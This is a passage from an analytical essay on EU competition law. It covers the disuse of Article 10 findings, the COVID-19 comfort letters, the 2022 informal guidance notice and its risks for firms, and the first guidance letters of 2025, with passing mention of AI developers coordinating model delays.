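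General guidance probably explains much of this. By 2009, firms could draw on block exemptions for distribution, joint research, specialisation and technology licensing, and on guidelines on how to apply the four conditions. The Commission revised several of these texts in the following years. It had also published guidance for particular sectors, such as maritime transport. One set of guidelines can help thousands of firms, and a supplier with a standard distribution contract would gain little from a letter of its own.

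A minority of respondents disagreed. They said that a lack of certainty had deterred some investments, and that companies had made some deals less efficient by restructuring them to fall under merger control, where they could still obtain formal clearance. Some respondents also thought the conditions for guidance letters were too tight, and asked for letters to cover complex products and market conditions. The European Commission replied that nobody had supplied concrete examples to support the last request. That is a reasonable point, but the lack of examples is fairly weak evidence against the request, because a company that abandons a plan on legal advice has little reason to describe it to a competition authority.

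The low number of requests is also only weak evidence that firms did not want certainty. A firm had to disclose its plans to the authority that could fine it, and was very likely to be refused a letter. Even a favourable letter would not bind a court, so many firms that wanted reassurance could reasonably have decided not to ask. Developers of an unprecedented agreement might have asked anyway if they thought a letter was the best they could get, but they could not have known from the notice whether the Commission would consider their question useful.

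The European Commission later accepted that its criteria had been part of the problem. In *Anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant market position*, a call for evidence from May 2022, it explained that it had deliberately drawn the 2004 criteria narrowly so that the notification system would not in effect return. It now considered that "such a very strict approach is no longer justified", because self-assessment had worked and businesses had accepted it. The strict criteria are probably the best single explanation for the lack of guidance letters. The Commission's fear was reasonable in 2004, since firms had once left it with more than 37,000 pending cases. It is less clear why the same strictness was still necessary in 2009, when the Commission had received very few requests and the number of open cases had fallen from 943 in 2000 to 225 in 2007.

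None of this fully explains why Article 10 went unused. Firms cannot apply for a finding, so neither low demand nor fear of too many applications can explain this in the same way, although regular findings might have encouraged firms to lobby for more. The European Commission gave two other reasons in 2009.

The first was legal. The Commission argued that "Community public interest" excludes findings made in the interests of individual companies, because Article 10 would otherwise replace the old exemption decision. It thought a finding should be used only to correct a national authority's approach or to signal to the network of national authorities how to handle a certain case. This is narrower than recital 14, in which the Council described the purpose as clarifying the law as well as ensuring consistency, and singled out new types of agreement. A finding could serve that purpose before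 any national authority had taken a wrong approach.

The second reason, according to the Commission, was that its cooperation with the national authorities had worked better than anyone anticipated in 2002, so it had not needed a formal finding to keep them consistent. They cooperate through the European Competition Network, where officials discuss policy and compare cases in working groups. The Commission's account seems plausible, and it would explain why it never had to correct an authority. But national judges hearing a contract dispute or a damages claim are not members of the network, and the officials' discussions produce nothing that a firm could show them.

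The Commission also had a more attractive tool, the commitment decision, for agreements that it might once have exempted. It exempted the Champions League arrangement in 2003, but dealt with the joint sale of German and English football rights through commitment decisions in 2005 and 2006. It exempted the cooperation between Air France and Alitalia in 2004, but dealt with two transatlantic airline alliances through commitments in 2010 and 2013. A commitment decision allowed the Commission to obtain changes to an agreement without declaring the result lawful. This was probably a better use of its staff than a finding of inapplicability, since it removed a competition problem. The firms benefited less, because they first had to face a preliminary assessment that their agreement raised concerns, and a national court could still find afterwards that it infringed Article 101.

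Article 10 was therefore available throughout this period, and its text would have allowed the Commission to clear an important new type of agreement. The Commission chose to interpret it narrowly. It could change that interpretation without waiting for the revision of the regulation, on which it consulted in 2025, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page.

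## 2020 to 2022: the COVID-19 comfort letters

In April 2020, the European Commission started reassuring individual firms in writing, apparently for the first time since 2004. The COVID-19 pandemic had caused shortages of hospital medicines, and manufacturers wanted to work together to relieve them without breaching competition law. The Commission revived the comfort letter under a new policy, the Temporary Framework, instead of using Article 10 or the 2004 notice. It answered one request in two days and another in about six. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) counted only these two letters before the Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022.

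The Commission and the national competition authorities had already signalled some tolerance in a joint statement issued through the European Competition Network in March 2020. According to *Business cooperation at the time of COVID-19*, a commentary on the first letter, they considered temporary cooperation to deal with shortages unlikely to cause problems and would not act against it if it was necessary. But the statement was general, and several firms and trade associations asked the Commission about their own plans.

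### What the Temporary Framework covered

The European Commission's *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020) applied from 8 April 2020. It covered cooperation to supply and distribute essential products and services that had become scarce, mainly because demand had risen rapidly. The main examples were medicines and equipment for treating COVID-19 patients. Monti (2020) pointed out in *Business Cooperation in Times of Emergency* that the framework did not address firms facing a collapse in demand.

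Some forms of cooperation raised no concern even under the ordinary rules. Manufacturers could ask a trade association to coordinate the transport of raw materials, add up their production figures or forecast demand in each member state. The association could also ask each firm separately whether it could fill a gap in supply. The main safeguard was that no firm should learn an individual competitor's figures.

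The Commission accepted that manufacturers might need to go further, exchange commercially sensitive information and coordinate which factory made which medicine. Otherwise they might all produce the same few drugs while others ran out. It acknowledged that such coordination would normally be a problem under EU competition law, but said it would tolerate it during the pandemic on three conditions:

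1. The cooperation had to be necessary to increase output in the most efficient way, in order to address or avoid a shortage of essential products.
2. It had to be temporary, lasting no longer than the risk of shortage or, in any event, the outbreak.
3. It had to be proportionate, going no further than the shortage strictly required.

Firms also had to document their exchanges and agreements and show them to the Commission on request. The Commission would count encouragement or coordination by a public authority in the cooperation's favour. It stated that temporary cooperation was allowed if an authority had made an "imperative request" for it. This was more generous than the usual rule, under which official encouragement is no defence, but a Commission policy statement could not change that rule for the courts.

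The Commission left the legal basis for its tolerance unclear. It wrote that cooperation meeting the three conditions would either be unproblematic under the competition rules or fall outside its enforcement priorities. The difference matters to a firm because it can at least show a judge the Commission's opinion that an agreement is lawful, whereas an agreement may still be void if the Commission merely has more urgent cases. Monti asked, "Which is it to be?" He also observed that the conditions reflected only two of the four requirements for exemption, efficiency gains and indispensability. The Commission did not mention the other two, a fair share for consumers and the survival of competition, although he thought it might have taken both as implied.

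Firms could seek informal guidance through a dedicated mailbox. According to its announcement, carried by EU Reporter, the Commission expected oral guidance to be enough in most situations. It was also prepared to write a comfort letter, "exceptionally and at its own discretion", for specific projects that firms had to implement quickly. A firm had to describe the companies and products involved, the planned cooperation, its benefits and the risks to competition. Unlike under the 2004 notice, it did not have to show that its legal question was new.

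### The letter to Medicines for Europe

The Commission sent its first comfort letter to Medicines for Europe on the day it adopted the framework. According to Monti, the association's members supply about 70% of medicines in Europe. The association had made its submission on 6 April 2020, two days before the letter, though it had also provided explanations earlier. On 2 April, two members of the Commission had written to drug manufacturers, asking them to increase production and work together.

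The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) describes a sudden rise in demand across Europe for medicines used in intensive care, such as deep sedatives, strong painkillers, muscle relaxants and antibiotics. Patients on ventilators needed particularly large amounts. Hospitals and distributors could not predict how the pandemic would spread, so some might order too little and others might stockpile, which would make shortages worse.

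The manufacturers planned to model demand, identify stocks and spare capacity, and shift production and stocks to where hospitals needed them. They could supply each other with active ingredients, decide jointly which site should switch to which medicine, and possibly coordinate distribution. Normally, competitors with such a large share of supply could expect an investigation if they divided up production in this way.

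In return, the association accepted several safeguards. Any pharmaceutical manufacturer could join, whether or not it belonged to the association. The participants had to keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of any agreement they made. They could exchange confidential information only where indispensable, and only in a forum that the Commission controlled. The association or an outside party would collect each company's data and pass on only combined figures.

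The letter did not cover discussion of prices, or coordination that was not strictly necessary to increase supply. As a condition of the letter's protection, the participants also agreed not to raise their prices by more than their costs justified. A manufacturer that profited unduly from the shortage would have lost that protection.

The cooperation could last until the risk of shortages, including in a possible second wave, had passed. The letter gave no end date and stated only that the Commission "may inform" the association when that happened. A manufacturer might therefore have had to work out for itself whether the letter still applied. Monti thought a fixed period, such as a year, might have helped firms plan production.

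The Commission concluded that, on the facts the association had described, the cooperation did not raise concerns under Article 101 "in the present exceptional circumstances". It did not say whether the agreement fell outside the prohibition or qualified for exemption. Nor did it mention fines, national courts, damages claims or its own freedom to reopen the matter. In a footnote, it recalled that self-assessment remained the rule. Ünekbaş (2022) wrote in *The Resurrection of the Comfort Letter* that the Commission always reminded recipients of its recent letters that the letters were not formal decisions, but neither COVID-19 letter contains such a reminder. The omission probably made little difference, since leaving out the reminder does not make a letter binding on a court.

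The Commission did not publish the letter until 29 April, as Bristows' *In response to COVID-19, the European Commission resurrects comfort letters* (2020) noted. Its three pages contained little legal reasoning that another industry could apply to its own plans. Monti compared it unfavourably with an 11-page letter that the US Department of Justice had sent to five distributors of protective equipment on 4 April. The department explained which parts of their cooperation fell outside antitrust law and why the rest was likely to benefit society. The US agencies had promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days, so a fuller explanation need not have taken much longer.

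### The letter on the vaccine event

Almost a year later, vaccines were in short supply. On 29 and 31 March 2021, the Commission held an online event where vaccine developers could meet suppliers of raw materials and companies with spare production capacity. More than 300 companies from 25 member states took part, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 29 / 03 / 2021* (2021). Two contractors, Ecorys and Sociedade Portuguesa de Inovação, organised the event for the Commission and asked for a comfort letter. They were in contact with the competition department from 19 March and received an answer on 25 March, four days before the event.

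The format created the competition problem because companies would hold private 20-minute meetings, which neither the organisers nor any uninvited company could join. Most participants operated at different levels of the supply chain, but some were direct competitors, and nobody else would be present to stop them from discussing prices.

The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021) restricted what the companies could discuss. In any meeting, they could share confidential information only as far as was needed to solve the supply problem. Direct competitors could not share any confidential information about competing products, including prices, costs, sales, customers and investment plans. If they thought solving a supply problem required such an exchange, they had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand. They also had to record the topics they discussed. The organisers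 had to remind participants of the competition rules and were also expected to keep a record of which companies had met.

The Commission wrote that organising and attending the event on those terms raised no concerns under Article 101. This comfort was much narrower than that given to Medicines for Europe, which allowed drug manufacturers to coordinate production under the Commission's supervision. Competitors at the vaccine event could do little more than talk, and the letter did not cover any other cooperation between them. If a vaccine developer met a supplier there and they later signed a contract, they had to assess for themselves whether it complied with competition law.

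In July 2021, the Commission hosted a similar event on COVID-19 treatments, with more than 250 participants. The European Commission's *Daily News 12 / 07 / 2021* (2021) states that the letter's principles continued to apply. One letter could thus guide a later project of the same kind, at least when the Commission was again the host.

### Why the Commission could answer within days

Many member states had reported that they were running out of medicines for COVID-19 patients or expected to very soon, and the European Medicines Agency had helped the Commission identify the risk of shortages. Officials therefore did not need a long investigation to establish that extra production would be useful.

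The Commission also wanted the cooperation. Its health department had asked drug manufacturers to start discussing it, and its industry department had set up the task force behind the vaccine event. The competition department could get much of the information it needed from colleagues, and the Commission could supervise the manufacturers' work. The Commission would also have found it awkward to penalise companies for doing what it had asked.

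Both projects were meant to increase output. Cartels usually harm customers by restricting output and raising prices, so a plan to make more medicine without discussing prices is relatively easy to defend. In the framework, the European Commission warned that it would not tolerate firms that used the crisis to limit production at consumers' expense. Monti recalled that the Commission had also shown little sympathy during the earlier financial crisis for struggling firms that wanted to restrict competition. He thought coordinated closures would be harder to approve than joint efforts to increase supply. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models would face a similar difficulty.

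The British government was prepared to go further. In April 2020, it promised to let dairy farmers coordinate reductions in supply. It planned to do this by a legal order suspending the competition rules, not by a letter from the competition authority.

Both projects were also temporary. The vaccine event lasted two days, and the manufacturers' cooperation was to end once the risk of shortages had passed. If the Commission had misjudged either project, the damage to competition would probably have been short-lived.

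Hausfeld's *The European Commission's comfort letters* suggests that the circumstances were new but the competition law questions perhaps were not. This might explain why the Commission did not use the 2004 notice, which it reserved for novel questions. The Commission itself cited urgency, according to Ünekbaş, who accepted that explanation for the two pandemic letters.

The Commission also could not have issued a finding of inapplicability as its first response, because the matter was urgent and third parties must have at least a month to comment. But it could have sent the comfort letter first and adopted a finding later. Monti argued for using Article 10 and asked, "What greater public interest are we waiting for?" A formal decision would have given the manufacturers more security, and its reasoning could have served as a model for other firms. He suspected that the Commission did not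 want to answer a request with a formal finding because this might revive the notification system. His suspicion fits the Commission's position in 2009, when it refused to let Article 10 replace the old exemption decision.

### Which of the five risks the letters covered

The letters made a Commission fine very unlikely for firms that kept to the conditions. Olivier Guersent, the head of the competition department, signed both. A manufacturer could have argued that the letters gave it the precise assurances from the competent authority that the Court of Justice required in *Schenker*.

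Older cases make it uncertain whether that argument would have succeeded. In *Langnese-Iglo*, the EU's Court of First Instance allowed the Commission to reopen a case despite an earlier comfort letter, partly because the Commission had reserved the right to act on new facts. In *Van den Bergh Foods*, the same court held that a firm could not rely on a favourable view merely because the Commission had made it public. Neither COVID-19 letter contains an express reservation like the one in *Langnese-Iglo*, and its absence would have helped the firms somewhat. But the Commission had tied its comfort to the pandemic and to the facts it had been given, so it could have argued that the letters no longer applied once supplies recovered.

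**A national fine** was also unlikely, though the letters did not rule it out. The Commission consulted the national authorities before sending each letter, but did not record whether they agreed. In the joint statement, the authorities had promised not to act against necessary, temporary measures. But this was only a policy statement, and they remained free to act because the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

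The letters did not remove the risk of **an unenforceable contract**. Edward, Lane and Mancano (2020) stressed in *EU law in the time of COVID-19* that competition authorities are not the only enforcers, so a party could still have asked a national court to treat the agreement as void. This risk probably mattered little to the drug manufacturers, who had commercial reasons to produce medicines that hospitals urgently wanted. The companies at the vaccine event did not need to sign anything there.

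**A damages claim** remained possible for the same reason. Edward and colleagues, who include a former Court of Justice judge, warned that an authority's promise not to intervene could not guarantee immunity, because competitors and consumers can sue. In practice, the ban on discussing prices and the limit on price increases would have made it harder for a customer to prove a loss.

The firms also had little protection if the Commission withdrew its support. It had not promised to give notice or wait for a particular event before doing so, and the letters' main justification would have weakened as the pandemic eased.

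Legislation could have protected the firms better. In the spring of 2020, the British government issued three orders that excluded certain kinds of cooperation from UK competition law. One allowed five ferry operators serving the Isle of Wight to coordinate timetables, routes and staff. Monti explained that firms that stayed within an order were immune from challenge under the UK prohibition on restrictive agreements, whereas a comfort letter left them open to private lawsuits. But the government had to anticipate what each industry would need, and EU competition law could still apply in the UK until the end of 2020. Monti preferred to leave such cases to an independent competition authority, because industries might lobby for orders that covered too much.

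### A precedent or a crisis exception

Hausfeld saw the framework as evidence that the Commission can adapt quickly, and wondered whether it might do the same for other public goals, such as protecting the environment. According to Ünekbaş, Guersent said in 2020 that the EU might keep using comfort letters after the crisis for green or digital projects.

The Commission also wrote to firms about matters unrelated to the pandemic. It gave feedback to GAIA-X, a consortium developing common rules for sharing data securely, and concluded that the project would have no appreciable effect on competition. In 2021, after finding that several carmakers had colluded over emissions technology, it sent them guidance on how to cooperate lawfully on technical matters. Ünekbaş regarded both documents as comfort letters in substance, although the Commission avoided the term. He objected that neither case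 was urgent and that the Commission's power to send such letters was doubtful.

Bristows wrote that the return of comfort letters, "if only temporarily", reflected the severity of the pandemic. The framework's record mostly supports this. The Commission called the procedure exceptional from the start and issued two letters in two and a half years, both for projects it had requested or hosted. GAIA-X shows that the Commission was willing to reassure firms outside an emergency. But it found no appreciable restriction of competition there, so it did not have to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harm, which is the hard question for an agreement that clearly limits competition.

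The Commission ended the framework on 3 October 2022 because supplies of essential products for preventing and treating COVID-19 no longer appeared to be a problem (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation*, 2022). The activities covered by the two letters had already ended (European Commission, *Antitrust rules and coronavirus*). If shortages returned, firms could ask for guidance under the 2022 notice, adopted the same day.

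## 2022: the revised notice on informal guidance

On 3 October 2022, the Commission replaced its 2004 notice. The new notice gives firms a better chance of getting a guidance letter. The Commission also promises that in principle it will not fine a firm for relying on its letter in good faith. Firms still have no right to an answer, and national authorities and courts may disregard a letter.

The European Commission had published a draft in May 2022 and taken comments until 21 June. In its call for evidence, the Commission wrote that an evaluation of its rules on cooperation between competitors and a consultation on sustainability had both confirmed that individual guidance was desirable where firms were genuinely uncertain. It expected published letters to help other firms in similar situations and to make enforcement more uniform across the EU.

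Some national authorities were already giving such guidance. In March 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *European Commission issues revised informal guidance notice* (2022), the Dutch authority informally approved two energy projects. In one, companies planned to buy electricity jointly from a wind farm. In the other, network operators wanted to use the same carbon price when calculating the value of grid investments. The German authority had reviewed plans by food retailers to support wages in the banana trade and to pay farmers extra for animal welfare. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission also wanted companies to ask it about specific agreements.

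### Which questions qualify

The European Commission states in point 4 of the notice that a request does not entitle a firm to guidance. Under point 6, it may issue a letter only if doing so is compatible with its enforcement priorities. It does not list those priorities, so it could turn down a request that meets every other condition.

Point 7 contains two tests, and an agreement must pass both on a first look at the facts and the law. The agreement must raise a *novel or unresolved question*, meaning one that EU law and the available public guidance do not answer clearly enough. There must also be an *interest in providing guidance*: a public answer has to add something to legal certainty. To judge this, the Commission considers one or more of the following:

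- how important the goods or services are, or could become, to the economy and especially to consumers
- whether the aims of the agreement matter for the Commission's priorities or the interest of the EU
- how much the firms have invested or will invest in connection with the agreement
- how common the practice is, or is likely to become, in the EU

A firm does not need all four factors in its favour. An agreement that requires little investment, as many AI safety agreements would, could qualify because of its aims. But a firm's own need for certainty is not one of the factors, and the Commission must see some benefit in a public answer.

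Points 8 and 9 keep the 2004 notice's exclusions for pending cases, hypothetical questions and abandoned agreements. The Commission only "normally" refuses guidance when a case is pending, but a customer or rival who sues early can probably still prevent the parties from getting a letter when they would most want one.

Firms may still ask about a planned agreement once their planning has reached "a sufficiently advanced stage". The Commission does not define this phrase. A detailed draft contract would probably be enough, but a general wish to cooperate would not.

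### From first contact to publication

Under point 13, a firm may discuss a request with the competition department informally and in confidence before filing it. This is worth doing because a formal request takes a lot of work. Point 12 requires the names of all the firms involved, the exact questions, and full information with supporting documents. The firm must explain why its question is novel or unresolved and why a public answer would be valuable. It must also give its own view of how Article 101 applies and declare that, as far as it knows, no national authority or court is dealing with the agreement.

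ETNO (2022), an association of European telecoms operators, wanted the Commission to drop the requirement that a firm seeking guidance give its own view of the law. Linklaters' *A new framework for informal guidance… but pitfalls remain* called it somewhat circular to make a firm analyse the question it wants answered, and noted that US authorities ask only for the facts. The requirement seems only partly reasonable to me.

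The requirement to answer the question discourages firms from using the Commission as a free legal adviser, but a firm that could answer confidently would not need a guidance letter. The Commission kept the requirement and added that firms need only answer to the best of their abilities.

The Commission will in principle rely on what the firm has submitted and will not process an incomplete request. Under point 14, it may also use other sources and ask the firm for more information. In exceptional cases, it may question "other selected parties", which could include customers and rivals. Under point 15, it may share and discuss the request with national authorities. Officials must observe professional secrecy rules throughout.

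The notice sets no deadline, but in point 17 the Commission promises to use its best efforts to tell the firm within a reasonable time what it intends to do. ETNO had asked for limits of 30 days to decide whether to accept a request and another 60 to issue the letter, and warned that firms would not use the procedure without these limits. It had also asked the Commission to give reasons when it refuses a request, but the Commission only has to inform the firm of the refusal in writing.

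*Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust informal guidance notice* (2022), the European Commission's press release for the new notice, presents it partly as a tool for firms facing emergencies. But the notice sets no timetable and has no special procedure for urgent requests. A firm must also show that its question is novel or unresolved, which the COVID-19 framework did not require.

If the Commission issues a letter, points 20 to 22 govern its contents and publication. The letter summarises the facts and gives the main legal reasoning. The Commission may answer only some of the questions, set an expiry date, or make the letter depend on particular facts. It then agrees with the firm on a public version that leaves out business secrets, and publishes that version on its website.

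ETNO objected to expiry dates because it wanted a letter to last as long as the agreement. An expiry date reduces certainty about later years, but it can make the earlier years more secure than an open-ended letter like the one to Medicines for Europe would.

### What a firm risks by asking

Point 18 carries over the 2004 rule that the Commission keeps a firm's information even after the firm withdraws its request, and can use that information to start an investigation. Under point 19, the Commission can open proceedings over the facts in a request even if the firm has not withdrawn the request.

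Suppose a firm has cooperated with two rivals for a year and asks whether the agreement is lawful. If the Commission decides not to issue a letter, it still has the participants' names, their documents, and the firm's own account of the legal difficulties. The two rivals are exposed as well, although they may not have joined the request. If the Commission shared the file, national authorities also know about the agreement, and the notice does not prevent them from opening their own case.

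Linklaters contrasted this with the United States, where the authorities do not give this kind of guidance on current or past conduct. An American firm therefore does not hand over evidence of something it has already done. A firm in the EU can get some of the same protection by asking before it carries out the agreement, but it must still disclose its plans and contacts with rivals.

The final notice did not resolve these concerns. Linklaters' *New Informal Guidance Notice* welcomed the wider scope for fact-finding but considered contact with third parties potentially the biggest problem. The Commission had added a promise to keep the applicant's information confidential but had not set out a procedure for doing so. Even a carefully worded question could reveal to a competitor that something was being planned.

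Mayer Brown thought the Commission was unlikely in practice to pursue an arrangement it had cleared, unless important new facts emerged. This is probably right, but it does not help a firm whose request fails. Confidential talks beforehand are the best way to limit that risk, since officials can indicate whether the question interests them before the firm files its documents. But point 18 covers information supplied "in the context of a request", and a cautious lawyer would assume this could include the preliminary talks.

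### The promise on fines and footnote 13

A guidance letter creates no rights or obligations (point 23), and the firm remains responsible for assessing its own agreement. The Commission may later examine the same agreement in formal proceedings (point 25). It will take the letter into account, but may depart from it if the facts, the market, the case law or its policy have changed, or if it or a complainant has found something new.

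In point 25, the Commission also promises that, in principle, it will not fine applicants for anything they did in good-faith reliance on a letter. This goes further than its 2009 statement that firms acting under genuine legal uncertainty were not at risk of a fine, because a firm with a letter does not have to prove that the law was uncertain.

The promise covers only applicants. It does not extend to a party to the agreement that does not join the request, or to a firm in another industry that copies an agreement from a published letter. All the parties to an agreement therefore have good reason to apply together.

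Under point 26, a guidance letter ceases to have effect if the information it was based on is materially inaccurate. Footnote 12 provides that a firm cannot claim good faith once the underlying facts have materially changed.

In footnote 13, the European Commission states that it can examine an agreement and fine the applicants without first modifying or revoking its letter. The footnote most likely concerns procedure, though it can read as withdrawing the promise. A firm is safe from fines if it relied on the letter in good faith, but the letter still being on the Commission's website does not prove that it did.

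Suppose the Commission issues a letter in 2027 to firms with a combined market share of 15%. Their share reaches 40% in 2029, and the Commission opens a case in 2031 without having revoked the letter. If the increase was a material change, the firms could not rely on the letter in good faith after 2029, and the Commission could fine them for the last two years, though the promise should still protect them for the first two.

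The outcome is harder to predict if the facts stay the same but the Commission changes its view of the law. Ünekbaş (2022), in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, reads the case law as allowing the Commission to override an earlier letter for that reason alone. It could then order the firms to end the agreement. A fine for the period before they knew of the new view would be hard to reconcile with point 25, since footnote 12 mentions only changes in the facts. But the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, and under footnote 13 the Commission does not have to announce its new view by first revoking the letter.

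A firm in that position could also argue that it had received the precise assurances that the Court of Justice required in *Schenker*. Ünekbaş notes that several Advocates General, who advise the Court, have accepted that Commission guidance can create reasonable expectations, particularly after a long time. But a letter that expressly creates no rights is an uncertain basis for this argument, so the firm would probably do better to rely on the promise itself.

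In practice, firms have to keep checking whether the facts in their letter still hold. They could make this easier by asking the Commission to name the facts that matter, such as a maximum market share, as point 21 allows it to do.

### National authorities, contracts and damages

Under point 27, guidance letters do not bind national authorities or courts, which may take account of them as they see fit. The promise on fines does not cover national fines. National authorities are less likely to take a different view later if the Commission has discussed the request with them, but they remain free to do so.

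In the draft, the Commission wrote that a letter could not prejudge the assessment of national authorities and courts. The final version of that sentence, in point 24, mentions only the EU courts. Linklaters thought the deletion helped preserve a letter's value as evidence. The deletion can have only a small effect, because point 27 still leaves national authorities and courts free to disagree.

A party that wants to leave an agreement can thus still argue in a national court that the contract is void, and a customer can still claim damages. Mayer Brown expected national courts to give the Commission's analysis significant weight, and there are good reasons to agree. A guidance letter has to include legal reasoning, which the old comfort letters often lacked. Since 2004, national judges have also been able to adopt the Commission's view that an agreement meets the four conditions.

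But the Commission bases its letter mainly on information from the firms that want the agreement approved, while an opponent in court can show the judge evidence that the Commission never saw. A letter would be most persuasive if the dispute were about a question of law, and less so if the parties disagreed about whether a milder restriction would have worked.

### What changed from the 2004 notice

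Under the revised notice, the Commission still decides whether to answer, keeps the information it receives and issues letters that bind nobody. The main differences are as follows.

| Subject | 2004 notice | 2022 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the law | No existing clarification | No sufficient clarity |
| Value of an answer | It had to appear useful | It must add value for legal certainty |
| Policy aims | Not listed | Commission priorities and the EU interest count |
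| Further fact-finding | Ruled out a letter | Allowed, exceptionally through third parties |
| Firm's own view of how Article 101 applies | Not required | Required, to the best of its abilities |
| Talks before filing | Not mentioned | Informal and confidential |
| Timing | No commitment | Best efforts to respond within a reasonable time |
| Fines | No promise | In principle none for good-faith reliance |
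| Revoking a letter | Not mentioned | Possible if the public interest requires |

Several of the improvements came from the consultation. The draft contained no promise on fines and did not mention a reasonable time. It also required a letter to provide "significant added value", which Linklaters considered stricter than the old requirement of usefulness. ETNO asked the Commission to return to the earlier wording, but the Commission removed the word "significant" instead.

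The Commission did not accept ETNO's proposal that guidance letters should bind it as long as the facts remained the same. ETNO had also wanted the unaffected parts of a letter to stay in effect if the facts changed, but under the final notice, a material inaccuracy makes the whole letter inoperative.

### Whether the revision adds much

Ünekbaş argued that most of the changes were cosmetic and that a guidance letter remained an "all-loss, no-gain" proposition, because firms reveal their plans in return for, at best, a letter that binds nobody. He considered the promise on fines largely illusory, because firms may still have to unwind an expensive project and the contracts that depend on it if the Commission strikes down their agreement.

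He also thought that firms could lose the promise too easily. In *Langnese-Iglo*, the arrival of new competitors justified reopening a case after a comfort letter, and he believed that even a slight shift in market shares might justify withdrawing a guidance letter. Firms could then lose protection because their agreement had won customers.

That is a real danger, but *Langnese-Iglo* concerned whether the Commission could re-examine an agreement, not whether a firm had lost its good faith and, with it, the promise on fines. The Commission could reasonably require a larger change before finding that a firm had lost its good faith. No court appears to have ruled on the point. A letter that stated the relevant market shares would avoid much of the problem.

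Ünekbaş also argued that the Commission has little reason to issue a letter on an agreement that looks like a restriction by object, because it can open proceedings instead. This would affect competitors who plan to limit what they sell, including AI developers who agree on a delay, more than firms that want to share research.

Slaughter and May's *European Commission adopts revised Informal Guidance Notice* was also sceptical. It pointed out that the revised notice kept several features that may have deterred firms from using the 2004 version, and that a request now required even more information.

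The European Commission said in its press release that firms doing business in new ways would benefit from more flexible conditions, and its *Report on Competition Policy 2022* (2023) called the new notice an important step towards easier compliance. The Commission believed that the 2004 notice had failed mainly because its criteria were too strict, in which case looser ones should lead to more letters. But if firms had stayed away mainly because the letters were of little use to them, the looser criteria would help less and the promise on fines would matter more.

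Most practitioners who welcomed the notice did so in moderate terms. Steinvorth wrote that the Commission had relaxed the criteria "somewhat" and hoped it would issue informal guidance more often. Bird & Bird's *The Informal Guidance Notice* (2022) found no radical changes but saw a growing willingness to offer legal certainty.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2023) expected the notice to be especially useful for cooperation between competitors and for small firms that find it hard to assess their own agreements. This may be optimistic about small firms, given how much a request has to contain. The ICC also thought it would be reasonable for the Commission to resume issuing comfort letters more generally. It observed that the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors mention informal guidance only in connection with sustainability. Firms with other aims can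 still apply, but may have to work harder to show that their agreement matters to the EU.

The critics seem right that, for contracts and damages claims, a letter offers little more than it would have under the 2004 notice, but they probably underrate two of the changes. A firm that mainly fears a Commission fine now has a written, though qualified, promise. The Commission can also ask further questions about a complicated agreement, whereas the 2004 notice would have required it to decline the request. Ünekbaş himself regarded the reference to the EU interest as truly new, though he doubted it would achieve much.

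All of this depended on whether the Commission would use its new discretion. Ünekbaş predicted that the Commission would again lament, in a future report, how reluctant firms were to ask for guidance. The Commission issued its first two letters under the notice in July 2025, almost three years after adopting it, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025).

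## 2024 to 2026: the first guidance letters and the review of Regulation 1/2003

On 9 July 2025, the Commission issued two guidance letters, both about competitors that wanted to buy together. Carmakers planned to negotiate patent licences as a group, and port operators planned to pool orders for electric vehicles that move containers. The Commission found that neither plan raised concerns under Article 101, provided the firms met certain conditions. Each letter took six to seven months, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). On 10 July 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on revising Regulation 1/2003, which contains Article 10. It does not appear to have published a proposal by early December 2026.

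Competitors that buy together can often get lower prices and pass some of the saving on to customers. But if they account for much of the demand, they may push prices so low that suppliers stop investing. Rivals that have a large part of their costs in common can also align their selling prices more easily, especially if they discuss their plans while they negotiate. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, these harms are unlikely if the group's combined market share is no more than 15% in both the markets where its members buy and the markets where they sell.

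### The German decision on the licensing group

A car with a 4G or 5G connection uses thousands of patented inventions. A patent is *standard-essential* if nobody can implement a technical standard without using it. Owners of such patents usually have to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but they have had long legal disputes with manufacturers over what that means. Licences for mobile communications patents are worth tens of billions of euros worldwide, according to *BMW, Mercedes, Thyssenkrupp and VW can negotiate jointly* (2024), a statement by Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt.

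The four companies in the title planned to negotiate with patent owners through an Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group. They argued that fewer meetings would reduce everyone's costs. Patent owners feared that the group would use its combined bargaining power against them.

On 10 June 2024, after what its president called extensive investigations, the German authority announced that it would tolerate the group. It looked separately at the licence market and the vehicle markets.

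The authority put the group's share of demand in the market for licences below 15%, even if further automotive companies joined. Phone makers and many other manufacturers need the same licences, so the car industry is a fairly small customer. The members' combined share was above 15% in some automotive markets, but the authority saw little risk that they would coordinate their car prices, because these licences usually make up less than 1% of the cost of producing a vehicle. The share may be much lower than 1%. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025), a critical commentary, gives an early-bird price of $29 per car for a 5G licence from Avanci, which licenses the patents of many owners together. For a car that costs $30,000 to build, that is about 0.1%.

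The authority attached several conditions:

- The group may negotiate only over standards that are not specific to cars.
- Patent owners must be free, in practice as well as in law, to refuse to deal with the group and negotiate with each company separately.
- Automotive suppliers must be able to take part.
- The members may exchange only the minimum of information, and must keep to the organisational measures they had proposed to ensure this.

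The group must also notify the authority before it extends its work to technologies more specific to cars or makes any other significant change. This German condition is useful because the companies at least know which changes matter and when to go back to the authority, whereas a firm with a guidance letter from the Commission has to work out for itself when the facts have changed too much.

### What a national clearance adds

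The word "tolerates" reflects the limits on national authorities that the Court of Justice confirmed in *Tele2 Polska*. Other authorities, the Commission and the courts remained free to take a different view of the licensing group. ip fray noted that even a group whose members all come from one country must comply with the competition law of every other country relevant to it.

Even so, the German decision made a fine unlikely in the country where all four companies are based. The authority also published an anonymised version of its letter, so patent owners, courts and other authorities could read its reasoning.

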